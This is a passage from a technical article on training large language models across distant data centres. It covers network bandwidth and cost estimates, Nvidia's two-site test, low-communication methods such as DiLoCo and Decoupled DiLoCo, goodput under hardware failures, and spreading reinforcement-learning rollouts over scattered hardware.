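| Gradients in 32-bit numbers, as for Llama 3 | 0.41 s | 4.8 s | 8.6% |
| Batch a fifth of the critical size | 0.22 s | 0.95 s | 23% |
| Batch of 94.4 million tokens, as for V4-Pro | 0.22 s | 0.41 s | 53% |
| Batch of 17 million tokens, the OLMo plateau | 0.22 s | 0.07 s | about 300% |

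The distance between sites hardly affects the result, which depends mainly on the batch size. That batch size comes from extrapolating a fitted curve to about 3,600 times as much data as the largest run used to fit it. Overlapping the exchange with computation would fix some of the worse cases, but not the last one, where the exchange takes three times as long as the step. More bandwidth would also help, up to a point. With a batch a fifth of the critical size, meeting the 5% target would take nearly 50 petabits per second per link, but the GPUs at the smallest site have a combined network bandwidth of only 44 petabits per second.

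The large batch also requires extra tokens, which Epoch AI doesn't count. By definition, a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum number of tokens, so 2,000 trillion would train the model no better than 1,000 trillion would in small batches. Distance is not the only reason for this, because a single campus with 3.7 million GPUs would also need large batches to keep them busy. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens is only about 300 per GPU.

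### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million to bury 4,800 km of cable containing 120 fibre pairs and $120 million for 240 switches at each site. That total is less than 1% of its $90 billion estimate for building the data centres, which excludes about $150 billion for the racks of chips.

The $90 billion estimate is about right for its date. Multiplying 10 gigawatts by the article's price of $12 million per megawatt would give $120 billion, but the price is per megawatt of computing equipment, and the 10 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. Dividing by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.35 leaves 7.4 gigawatts of equipment, which would cost $87 to $89 billion. (Its footnote has 7.7 gigawatts, which matches a factor of 1.3.) IREI's *Data center construction costs rise 21% per-MW* reports that prices have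 since risen by an average of 21% per megawatt in the 2026 edition of the cost guide Epoch AI used, which would bring the total to about $105 billion.

More seriously, the network figure leaves out the optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light for the long-distance fibre and back. Each link needs 7,500 modules of 800 gigabits per second at each end, so the whole ring needs 345,000. Cignal AI's *800g coherent pluggable shipments to exceed 1b revenue in 2026* (2025) forecast that the whole market would ship just over 200,000 such modules in 2026 for just over $1 billion, or roughly $5,000 each. At that price the transceivers would cost $1.7 billion, four times as much as everything Epoch AI included.

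Its allowance for amplifiers, at most $4.8 million, also seems low. With one amplifier per fibre every 80 km, the ring would need about 14,400, so the allowance works out to about $330 each.

Even so, a network of a little over $2 billion would add only about 2.4% to the original construction estimate, and less than 1% once the chips are included, so it is still cheap compared with what it connects. Getting the parts may be harder than paying for them, as this one ring would use more long-distance 800-gigabit modules than the forecast for the entire market in 2026. Cisco (2026) lists modules that reach over 1,000 km on amplified fibre, well beyond the ring's average hop of 209 km. But nobody has announced anything close to 6 petabits per second on one link. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps notes on multi-site training, quotes a Microsoft executive's 2025 figure of up to 400 terabits per second for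 the company's AI network, a fifteenth as much.

### A test between Chicago and Virginia

In 2025 Nvidia reported a real training run across this kind of distance. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs at one data centre in Chicago. They then trained it on the same number of GPUs split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, twice the theoretical time for a straight glass fibre. The two-site run reached over 96% of the single-site speed, and the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic throughput used for training fell from 51% to 49%.

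Nvidia kept tensor, context and expert parallelism within each site and summed gradients in three stages, a method it calls a hierarchical all-reduce. GPUs at each site first combined their gradients so that each held the site's total for one slice. The sites then added their slices over the long link, and the GPUs at each site shared the finished slices. The software also cut the transfer between sites into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing, which hid most of the delay. Each site kept a full set of the optimiser's data, so none of it had to cross the link.

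This is the best public evidence that synchronous training can work over 1,000 km, but the test used two sites and 3,072 GPUs, far fewer than 23 sites and 3.7 million GPUs. Nvidia's account also omits the link's bandwidth and the batch size, so it is impossible to tell how much slack the test had.

A simulation by engineers at Corning, a maker of optical fibre, gave a much less favourable result. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) modelled the training of GPT-3 at two sites with up to 8,192 GPUs in total. Below 10 km, nearly all of the communication overlapped with computation. At 1,000 km, training on H100s took about 26 times as long as with the sites side by side, or 17 times with hollow-core fibre. With the older and slower A100s, it took only about 4 times as long, because more of the delay overlapped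 with their longer computing time.

The disagreement probably arises because the simulated sites exchange gradients with a separate all-reduce for every layer. If the exchanges for GPT-3's 96 layers run one after another and the fibre delays each by 10 milliseconds, the delays total about a second per step, regardless of bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth in a smaller simulated setup made less than one percentage point of difference. The simulation also assumes that GPUs run at their theoretical peak speed, which real ones don't reach, so it underestimates the computation time available to cover the delays.

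Nvidia's measured result deserves more weight than the simulation, but the simulation is a useful warning that ordinary settings can fail badly over long distances. Li and colleagues found something similar in tests on real hardware. Large messages used a long link much better than small ones, and a 2 GB all-reduce needed manual tuning once the clusters were more than 100 km apart.

### Searching for the best arrangement

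Tuning such a run by hand is slow because the choices affect one another. Li and colleagues, at Meta and Harvard, built ScaleAcross Explorer (May 2026) to search for good combinations automatically. The program takes the model's dimensions, the batch size and a description of the chips and network. It then varies how many chips share each kind of parallelism, whether data or pipeline parallelism crosses the long link, how many layers and sequences a pipeline stage handles at a time, and in what order. A model with 100 layers and 20 stages can be divided in trillions of ways, so the program can't try every combination. Instead, it estimates the step time for a random sample and then makes small changes to the best ones. Finally, it recommends network settings for the best combination it finds.

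Its time estimates come from a testbed of several H100 clusters, with spools of up to 500 km of fibre to imitate distance. The researchers switched off links between the clusters to create oversubscription ratios from 1:1.33 to 1:16.

Li and colleagues found that the better form of parallelism to use between data centres depends on the model and the batch size. *CrossPipe* (2025) had concluded that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible option. At 1:16, a model with 17 billion parameters and no experts trained 28% faster with data parallelism across the link when the batch was large. With small batches, pipeline parallelism was faster because its traffic shrinks with the batch, while gradient traffic doesn't. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters and 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster.

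The reported speed-ups, measured as reductions in step time, are up to 64.62% over Meta's production configuration, which makes training 2.83 times as fast, and up to 37.59% over the best earlier optimiser, an academic program called Sailor. Both figures come from small tests. The first is for the 17-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs with a heavily oversubscribed network. On the same cluster, the gain fell to 0.12% in the most favourable conditions. The second is for the mixture-of-experts model on 128 GPUs, in two clusters 10 km apart.

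A ratio of 1:16 is also far worse than Meta's large runs have faced so far. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives 1:2.8 between the buildings of its cluster. When Li and colleagues simulated a production run on 100,000 GPUs, the program reduced step time by only 1.04% to 8.10%, with the smallest gain at the longest delay. Engineers had evidently already tuned that run well. The program looks most valuable for owners whose links are poor or whose settings come from a different kind of cluster. The longest delay in most of the large simulations was one millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fibre, which is far short of Nvidia's distance.

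### What long fibre has to deliver

The formula for exchange time assumes that every packet arrives. Longer routes lose more packets, and each loss causes a longer delay because the sender detects it later. Li and colleagues report that packet loss between Meta's regions is over 20 times as high as inside a building. When they simulated a loss rate of 0.02% and raised the delay from 50 microseconds to one millisecond, training steps became 1.3 times as long with data parallelism across the link and 1.93 times as long with a pipeline. Without losses, the same increase in delay lengthened steps by only 7% and 10%, respectively.

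Spreading packets over many paths works well inside a data centre, but over longer distances it can also limit the speed of each connection, because the network card has to track every packet in transit. One common Nvidia card can track 512 packets per connection, or about 2 MB. At a delay of one millisecond, that caps each connection at 16 gigabits per second. Opening more connections raises the total limit but uses more of the card's resources.

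Congestion also causes packet loss. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when gradients from a distant site arrive while the receiving site's network is busy with local traffic. The congestion warning takes milliseconds to reach the sender, which keeps transmitting at full speed in the meantime, so switches drop large numbers of packets. They propose storing the overflow in spare buffers at the receiving site until the congestion clears, which shortened steps by up to 14% in their simulations. *GeoPipe* (2025) instead used an optical network designed to lose no packets to connect 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres.

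Fibre operators normally aim for links that deliver error-free data 99.999% of the time. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, asked whether training needs anything so good. His simulations cover DiLoCo, a method in which sites train separately for a number of steps and then exchange their accumulated changes, so they don't directly describe an exchange at every step. He found that the link had to meet three requirements:

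- **Fidelity.** The update had to arrive with a signal about 50 times as strong as the errors in it (17 decibels). Five bits per number were enough for that, instead of the usual 16.
- **Availability.** Each site could miss 2% of the exchanges at little cost. Missing 10% raised the final loss by about 2.4%.
- **Exact scale bits.** To save space, each block of 32 numbers shares one scale factor. Errors in the other bits acted like mild noise, but an error in the scale corrupts the whole block. When Reddy let one scale bit in a million go wrong while training a language model with 70 million parameters, the run collapsed.

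On a 1,000 km link, sending each value in five bits instead of 16 tripled the number of values each wavelength of light could carry per second. This compression needs no change to the fibre. Tolerating more downtime added only another 6%.

Sending five bits per number plus the shared scales would cut the exchange in Epoch AI's ring from 216 to about 87 milliseconds. This might not work, because sites in a ring would have to recompress the partial sums at every hop, and errors could build up. In Reddy's tests, all sites sent their updates to a central hub instead. The five-bit and 2% figures also come from a toy model with 22,000 parameters. One bit was enough for the 70-million-parameter model early in training, but Reddy has not measured what a language model needs late in training, when the remaining improvements are small and noise may do more damage.

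## Letting sites train apart and synchronise rarely

A developer whose sites lack fast fibre can use low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results once every many steps instead of at every step. The copies drift apart in between, so the finished model differs from the one a single data centre would have produced, and it may be slightly worse.

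Google has done much of the published work on this, beginning with DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted the method from federated learning, which trains a model on many phones or other devices without collecting their data in one place.

### Inner steps and outer steps

All $k$ sites start each round with the same parameters, $\theta^{(t-1)}$. Site $i$ then takes $H$ ordinary training steps, called inner steps, on its own share of the data without contacting the others, and ends up with parameters $\theta_i^{(t)}$. In the main experiments $H$ was 500, and every site used AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.

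Each site then works out how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average the differences:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right).$$

DiLoCo treats this average as if it were a gradient, the "outer gradient", and a second optimiser uses it to update the shared parameters. The simplest choice would be to subtract $\Delta^{(t)}$, which just averages the sites' models. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. In its common form, with their settings (a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9), the outer step is

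$$v^{(t)} = 0.9\,v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - 0.7\left(\Delta^{(t)} + 0.9\,v^{(t)}\right).$$

Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 1.00 and two sites end at 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. With momentum, the shared parameter moves by 0.106 to 0.894, slightly further than at either site. The movement per round grows towards seven times the average difference if later differences are in the same direction, but the contributions mostly cancel if the directions vary.

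Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, point out that $\Delta$ is generally not the gradient of any function. The case for DiLoCo is therefore mostly experimental.

The first experiments were small. In the main one, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters, starting from a partly trained version. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token; lower is better). Synchronous training with the same total batch reached 15.30 and exchanged data 500 times as often. However, a single copy that processed the same amount of data in eight times as many steps reached 14.72. DiLoCo took less time than training the single copy, but reached a worse perplexity for the same amount of computation.

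The method also worked well when workers missed exchanges. When each worker had a 50% chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised it by 2.9%. Longer gaps do harm because the copies drift further apart. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the copies' average change then becomes a less accurate estimate of the change synchronous training would have produced.

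### Less traffic in total, the same at the peak

If two sites trained Llama 3 405B together, each exchange at 16 bits per parameter would send 6.5 terabits in each direction. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, so synchronising at every step would require a little over 1 terabit per second on average. With $H = 500$, the sites would exchange data once every 52 minutes, and the average would fall by a factor of 500, to 2.1 gigabits per second.

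Each exchange is still as large as before, though, and in the basic method the sites stop training until it finishes. Over a 2.1-gigabit link, the exchange would take another 52 minutes, leaving the chips idle half the time. Cutting the pause to 5% of the training time between exchanges requires a 42-gigabit link. To finish the exchange within the length of one step, the owner would need the same terabit link as for synchronous training, which would go unused for the other 499 steps.

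Charles and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated Llama 3 405B with slower steps of 26 seconds. Synchronising every 100 steps cut the required bandwidth from 126.5 to 2 gigabits per second if the chips were to compute half the time, but only from 323.8 to 126.5 if they were to compute 99% of the time.

### Sending the model in pieces

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to smooth out these bursts.

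One method divides the model into fragments of three layers and synchronises each fragment once per 100 steps, at a different time from the others. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so the most data sent at once falls by a factor of eight, while the total stays the same.

The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the combined version arrives, each site blends it with its own, which has changed in the meantime. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Steps in a large run last several seconds, so a ten-step delay is far longer than signals need to cross a continent.

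Finally, the sites send each number in four bits, one for the sign and three for an exponent. This format can represent only powers of two, but the receiving site adds the numbers in 32-bit precision, and the researchers saw no loss of quality.

The table gives their simulated bandwidth requirements for training a model with 100 billion parameters while keeping the chips computing 95% of the time. Each row adds one change to the row above.

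| Method | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism, synchronising every step | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo, synchronising every 100 steps | 49.4 |
| With fragments | 11.0 |
| With overlap | 5.2 |
| With four-bit numbers | 1.1 |

The last figure is not far above the long-run average of 0.8, so the peak cannot fall much further. In a real test, two replicas trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. They reached the same loss as data parallelism, 2.45, and exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418.

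DiLoCo needs more memory because each site also stores the last shared parameters and the outer momentum. These increase the memory needed for parameters and optimiser data by about two thirds. When the model is synchronised in fragments, most of the extra data can stay in the host computers' ordinary memory until its fragment is due to be synchronised. This reduces the increase in chip memory to about 2% for the 100-billion-parameter model.

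Sparsification also shrinks an update, by sending only some of its values, either the largest or a random selection. In Douillard and colleagues' tests this did noticeably more harm than lowering the precision, especially when the selection was random. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a common remedy called error feedback. The sender stores the difference between the update it computed and the one it sent, and adds it to later updates.

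Four bits seems close to the limit without such remedies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which describes Google's newest version of the method, reports that four bits raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09% compared with 16. Two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%.

### What training apart costs in quality

Charles and colleagues measured the quality penalty most carefully. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, nearly always on about 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the settings separately for ordinary data parallelism and for DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps.

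A percentage increase in loss is hard to interpret on its own, but their results allow a conversion into computing power. For ordinary training, they found that loss falls roughly as $N^{-0.0953}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The number of tokens grows in proportion to $N$, so the computation grows as $N^2$. If DiLoCo's loss is higher by a factor $r$, making up the difference takes about

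$$r^{\,2/0.0953} \approx r^{21}$$

times as much computation. The table applies this to eight replicas.

| Parameters | Increase in loss | Computation needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 180 million | 2.3% | 1.6 times |
| 550 million | 1.7% | 1.4 times |
| 1.3 billion | 1.3% | 1.3 times |
| 2.4 billion | 1.1% | 1.25 times |

Epoch AI reads the same paper as showing that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. That is a fair average for the model sizes in the table, but too pessimistic for the larger models. Epoch AI also suggests, as a naive extrapolation, that 10,000 nodes would need 6 times as much computation as centralised training. This multiplies the computation by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in nodes, and goes far beyond the data, which stop at eight nodes. It also assumes that the penalty is the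 same for models of every size, whereas Charles and colleagues got better predictions from a formula in which the effect of extra replicas depends on model size.

Assuming that the penalty will keep shrinking is just as risky. With four replicas, it fell from 2.0% at 35 million parameters to 0.26% at 2.4 billion. Charles and colleagues then trained two larger models, whose reported losses imply penalties of 0.27% at 4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion. (Their table prints 0.18% for the 4-billion model, but the losses beside it, 2.230 and 2.224, differ by 0.27%.) Their fitted curves had predicted that four replicas would match data parallelism at 4 billion parameters and do slightly better at 10 billion. They chose the settings for these two models using formulas instead of fresh tuning, which may explain part of the shortfall. They tested eight replicas only up to 2.4 billion parameters.

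At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two replicas achieved a 0.19% lower loss than ordinary training, but DiLoCo with a single replica also did better than ordinary training. The gain evidently comes from the outer momentum, which a developer with one data centre could also use. Four replicas raised the loss by 0.48% relative to single-replica DiLoCo, which would take about 10% more computation to offset.

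A comparison at equal computation leaves out two advantages of DiLoCo. The best total batch size was about twice as large with eight replicas as with one, so a run needs about half as many sequential steps. The loss penalty also seems to shrink with longer training. When Douillard and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model with four replicas, its loss was 2.2% higher than with data parallelism after 25 billion tokens and 0.8% higher after 250 billion. Developers now routinely train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the longer runs are more relevant.

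Adding more replicas soon brings little benefit. In the original DiLoCo tests, going from 8 replicas to 64 used eight times as much computing power but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### Learners that never wait

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep pace. If one site slows down or fails, the others eventually have to wait for its next fragment. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes that requirement.

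It divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner holds a whole copy of the model and trains on its own data, using data parallelism and other ordinary methods internally. The learners exchange updates through a central program, the synchroniser, which holds the shared parameters and performs the outer steps. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips, and has one part for each learner.

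The model has 24 fragments, and the synchroniser handles one at each step. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress. In most of Google's experiments the quorum was one learner. The synchroniser then fetches the fragment from every learner that has reported, merges the versions, applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. Learners keep training throughout and swap in the new fragment when it arrives, normally two steps later.

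A quorum of one prevents stalls, but it could leave most learners out of most updates. The synchroniser therefore allows a grace window, a short extra wait in otherwise unused time. If steps last 5 seconds, it has 10 seconds for each fragment. If reaching the quorum takes 1 second and merging and sending take 4, that leaves 5 seconds of slack. The synchroniser can use part of this slack to wait for slower learners without delaying any of them.

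Learners that run at different speeds also contribute different amounts of work. The synchroniser gives each one the weight

$$w = \text{tokens} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{steps}},$$

counted since the learner last received that fragment. A learner that processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets twice the weight of one that processed 12 million in 12 steps. If a learner has lost half its chips and needed 24 steps for 12 million tokens, it gets only a quarter of the full weight, because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

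Google's team also had the synchroniser average the lengths and directions of the updates separately, which keeps the size of the outer step steady as the number of learners changes. Under plain averaging, updates from different learners largely cancel because they point in almost unrelated directions, and the average of eight is about 35% as long as each one. With 16 learners, the change raised a small model's average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text benchmarks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on vision benchmarks.

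After a long interruption, a learner copies the current model and optimiser data from a healthy learner and rejoins. Because the exact course of training depends on which learners report in time, errors would normally be very hard to reproduce. The system therefore records every such event so that engineers can replay a run and get bit-for-bit identical results.

### Failures and goodput

Goodput is the share of allocated machine time spent on useful training steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, reports 88% goodput under heavy hardware failures, compared with 27% for data parallelism.

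Both figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails once a year on average, so a chip fails about every 26 seconds. Reconfiguring the system after a failure takes tens of seconds, so a conventional job has hardly recovered from one failure before the next.

The 27% is for a job that can't continue without its failed hardware. Google already has an "elastic" form of data parallelism that removes the affected block of chips and, after a pause, continues with a smaller batch. This method reaches 58% in the same simulation. Decoupled DiLoCo gets about 1.5 times as much useful time from the machines as the elastic method does, rather than the 3.3 times that the announcement's figures imply.

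| Simulated chips | Data parallelism, fixed | Data parallelism, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The improvement comes from confining each failure to one learner. With eight learners, 1.2 million chips behave like eight separate elastic jobs of 150,000 chips each, and goodput is 88%, the same as for one such job.

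Google's team calls its simulated failure rate aggressive, and it is probably too high for an ordinary cluster. During 54 days of Llama 3's training, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 GPUs, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would together fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. For 150,000 to 300,000 chips, the simulated goodput is 80% to 88% with elastic data parallelism and 96% to 98% with eight learners. That 10% to 20% advantage is still valuable on such an expensive cluster. The comparison also leaves out the fault-tolerant data parallelism that Meta developed for 100,000 GPUs.

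Goodput measures how much time the chips spend on training steps, not how much the model improves per step. If eight learners needed 1.25 times as much computation, as in the 2.4-billion-parameter test by Charles and colleagues, that would cancel a 20% advantage.

Google tested the effect on quality by training real models on roughly a thousand chips while imitating the simulated failures. In the announcement, Gemma 4 models average 64.1% on benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with data parallelism. The paper has a similar result for Decoupled DiLoCo, with a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaging 64.2% across fourteen text and vision benchmarks with eight learners and simulated failures. The data-parallel runs ranged from 64.3% to 64.5% depending on the simulated failures, so the difference between the methods is about as small as the variation between runs.

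Decoupled DiLoCo did less well in shorter runs. After 72 billion tokens, another 5-billion-parameter model scored lower with eight learners than with data parallelism on all seven vision benchmarks, by 2.1 points on average. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 141 billion tokens scored lower on six of the seven, by 0.9 points on average. Text scores were level or slightly higher in both cases. With a 2-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo was slightly behind at 26 billion tokens but ahead on both text and vision at 1.3 trillion. This fits the earlier evidence that long training reduces the penalty.

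### Older chips and spare capacity

In a synchronous run, the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest, so developers normally use one type. With DiLoCo, only the chips within a learner need to match.

Google's team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four learners with TPU v5p chips and four with another generation (v6e according to the announcement, v5e in one passage of the paper). The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of artificial variation. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100%, but the average vision score dropped from 37.6 to 25.7 because most updates came from a single learner. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%.

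These speed differences are modest. If a pool combined current chips with much older ones, or chips from different manufacturers, some learners could be several times slower than others. This experiment doesn't cover that case.

Learners can also join for part of a run, which lets an owner use chips that are free only at certain hours. In another test, four learners trained throughout and twelve more joined at times, with total computation held constant. Training took 62% as long as with four learners alone, compared with 80% when the team added the same chips to a data-parallel run. The loss rose by 0.23%.

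### Eight learners in four regions

In the most realistic test of distance, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training steps were about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre. Douillard describes the run as more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronous training.

That factor comes mainly from the slow links. A 16-bit gradient for 12 billion parameters is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 to 96 seconds to send at those speeds, and data parallelism has to send one at every step. A developer who planned to train synchronously would have bought more bandwidth, as Nvidia presumably did for its test between Chicago and Virginia. Google's team itself calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". For the 12-billion-parameter run, the paper also reports only speed and gives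 no benchmark scores. The run does show that ordinary links between data centres can be enough for a model of this size.

The announcement's bandwidth figures, 0.84 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 for data parallelism, come from a separate simulation. It covers a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. Without four-bit numbers, Decoupled DiLoCo would need about four times as much bandwidth, 3.3 gigabits per second. With five-second steps, the requirements fall to 0.17 and 40 gigabits per second. Data parallelism needs more than 200 times as much bandwidth in both cases, but the absolute figures apply only to small models.

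### Results outside Google and at larger scale

Outside groups have reproduced the basic DiLoCo method several times, and start-ups have used it or close variants to train models with 10 billion parameters or more over the public internet. But according to Google's team, the modified version in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) did worse than data parallelism even in pretraining. The team takes this as a sign that later fine-tuning won't repair a weaker pretrained model.

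Several variants try to reduce the remaining overhead. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) aims to cut the communication that makes sites stop and wait. *LoRDO* (2026) combines rare synchronisation with low-rank optimisation, which represents large updates by much smaller matrices. *LACCO* (2026) lets sites communicate while they accumulate updates locally. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) combines local training with exchanges between only some of the sites at a time.

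All of this evidence comes from runs much smaller than frontier training runs. Google's largest Decoupled DiLoCo run with benchmark scores trained the 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and took about $3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, roughly 1/320 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Google also trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters and got results comparable to data parallelism, but V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and 1.6 trillion in total.

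Bandwidth is unlikely to be the obstacle at that size. With 24 fragments and four-bit numbers, V4-Pro would send 267 gigabits per step. At five seconds per step, that would take about 53 gigabits per second. This is more than ten times what the four-region run had, but cheap for a company with its own fibre. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design, each link in the ring would need about 2.5 terabits per second instead of 6,000.

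However, that design has 23 sites, and Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo with at most 16 learners. A small model's vision scores were already somewhat lower with 16 learners than with eight. The owner could reduce the number of learners by training neighbouring sites synchronously in groups of two or three, with each group acting as one learner. Only the links within each group would then need the enormous bandwidth of the original design.

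## Reinforcement learning, data generation and serving on scattered hardware

Low-communication training lets sites exchange data less often, but they still have to merge their copies of the model. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing power goes to generating rollouts, which sites can do without exchanging data with one another. Each site can generate thousands of rollouts and send back only the text.

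Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* points out that the trainer still needs dense, tightly connected chips, while the generating machines only have to handle many requests in parallel. Fireworks sells rollout capacity, so it stands to gain from this argument, but other groups' measurements mostly support it.

### One round of the loop

A round begins when a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, goes to the generating machines, which hold copies of the model and make several attempts at each task. A coding model also needs an environment where it can edit files and run programs, usually a virtual machine. These virtual machines run on ordinary processors, which can be at a different site from the AI chips.

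A scorer then grades each attempt, for example by checking the answer or running tests on the code. The trainer receives the rollouts and scores and compares the attempts at each task. In a common method called GRPO, an attempt's "advantage" depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so before any rescaling the correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. The trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. This update works like a pretraining step and needs the same fast links. The trainer then sends the new parameters to the generating machines.

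Only this last transfer is large. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by the start-up Prime Intellect that trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 rollouts per round. At 10,000 tokens per rollout and four bytes per token, each batch would take up 164 MB. The parameters took up 62 GB, nearly 400 times as much, and every copy of the model needed them.

### Sending out the new parameters

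Inside one cluster this is quick. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports updating several terabytes of parameters in about 2 seconds. Between sites it depends on the link. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up 16 GB. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, one copy takes

$$\frac{16 \times 8\ \text{gigabits}}{1\ \text{gigabit per second}} = 128\ \text{seconds},$$

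compared with 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. The machines needed about 45 seconds to generate a batch, so with the slow link they would spend most of their time waiting.

Most of this data is unnecessary, because few of the numbers change from one step to the next. Generating machines usually hold parameters in bf16, a 16-bit format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives 0.019 as a typical size for a parameter, and near that number the available values are about 0.00012 apart. At the learning rate Ruan and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, a parameter moves by only roughly 0.000001 per step. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up, but the rounded bf16 value changes only about once in 120 steps.

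By this estimate, about 0.8% of typical parameters change in each step. Ruan and colleagues measured about 1% for the 8-billion-parameter model and between 1.1% and 2.6% for several others, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Pretraining typically uses learning rates about a hundred times as high, so the same method would save much less.

The trainer can therefore send just the new values and their positions. To save more space, Ruan and colleagues store each position as the distance from the previous changed parameter, which usually fits in one byte. An update to the 8-billion-parameter model shrank from 15.6 GB to 202 MB and took 2.9 seconds to send from the United States to Canada over a link of at most 1 gigabit per second. The receiver reconstructs the parameters exactly, so the compression does not affect the model's quality.

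The table shows how long one copy takes to arrive if the link runs at full speed.

| What the trainer sends | Size | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, in full | 16 GB | 2.1 minutes | 13 seconds |
| The same model, changes only | 0.2 GB | 1.6 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| INTELLECT-2, in full | 62 GB | 8.3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Fireworks AI's example of a frontier model, in full | 1,100 GB | 2.4 hours | 15 minutes |
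| The same model, changes only | 22 GB | 2.9 minutes | 17 seconds |

A typical update from Fireworks AI is 50 times smaller than the full model. The company still sends a full copy occasionally, so its total traffic over 50 steps fell by a factor of about 17, or 94%.

When updates are small, distance reduces throughput only a little. Ruan and colleagues came within 1.3% to 8.9% of the throughput they calculated for a single data centre with very fast links. Spreading four generating GPUs over four regions instead of one reduced throughput by 14% with small updates and by 83% when they sent the full model. The tests were small, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and at most 12 generating GPUs, and the trainer always stayed at one site.

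The machines that generate data also don't have to be identical. In a pool of Nvidia A100s and slower L40s, Ruan and colleagues gave each GPU work in proportion to its speed, which raised throughput by 26% to 36% over equal shares. If a machine disappears, the others take over its unfinished tasks and nothing has to restart.

They also report up to 1.59 times as many tokens per dollar as on a reserved cluster. Part of that advantage comes from rounding, because the cluster came in blocks of eight GPUs and they had to price 16 H100s for a job that needed the equivalent of 12. Without the rounding, the figure is about 1.19 times.

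### Learning from an older model's rollouts

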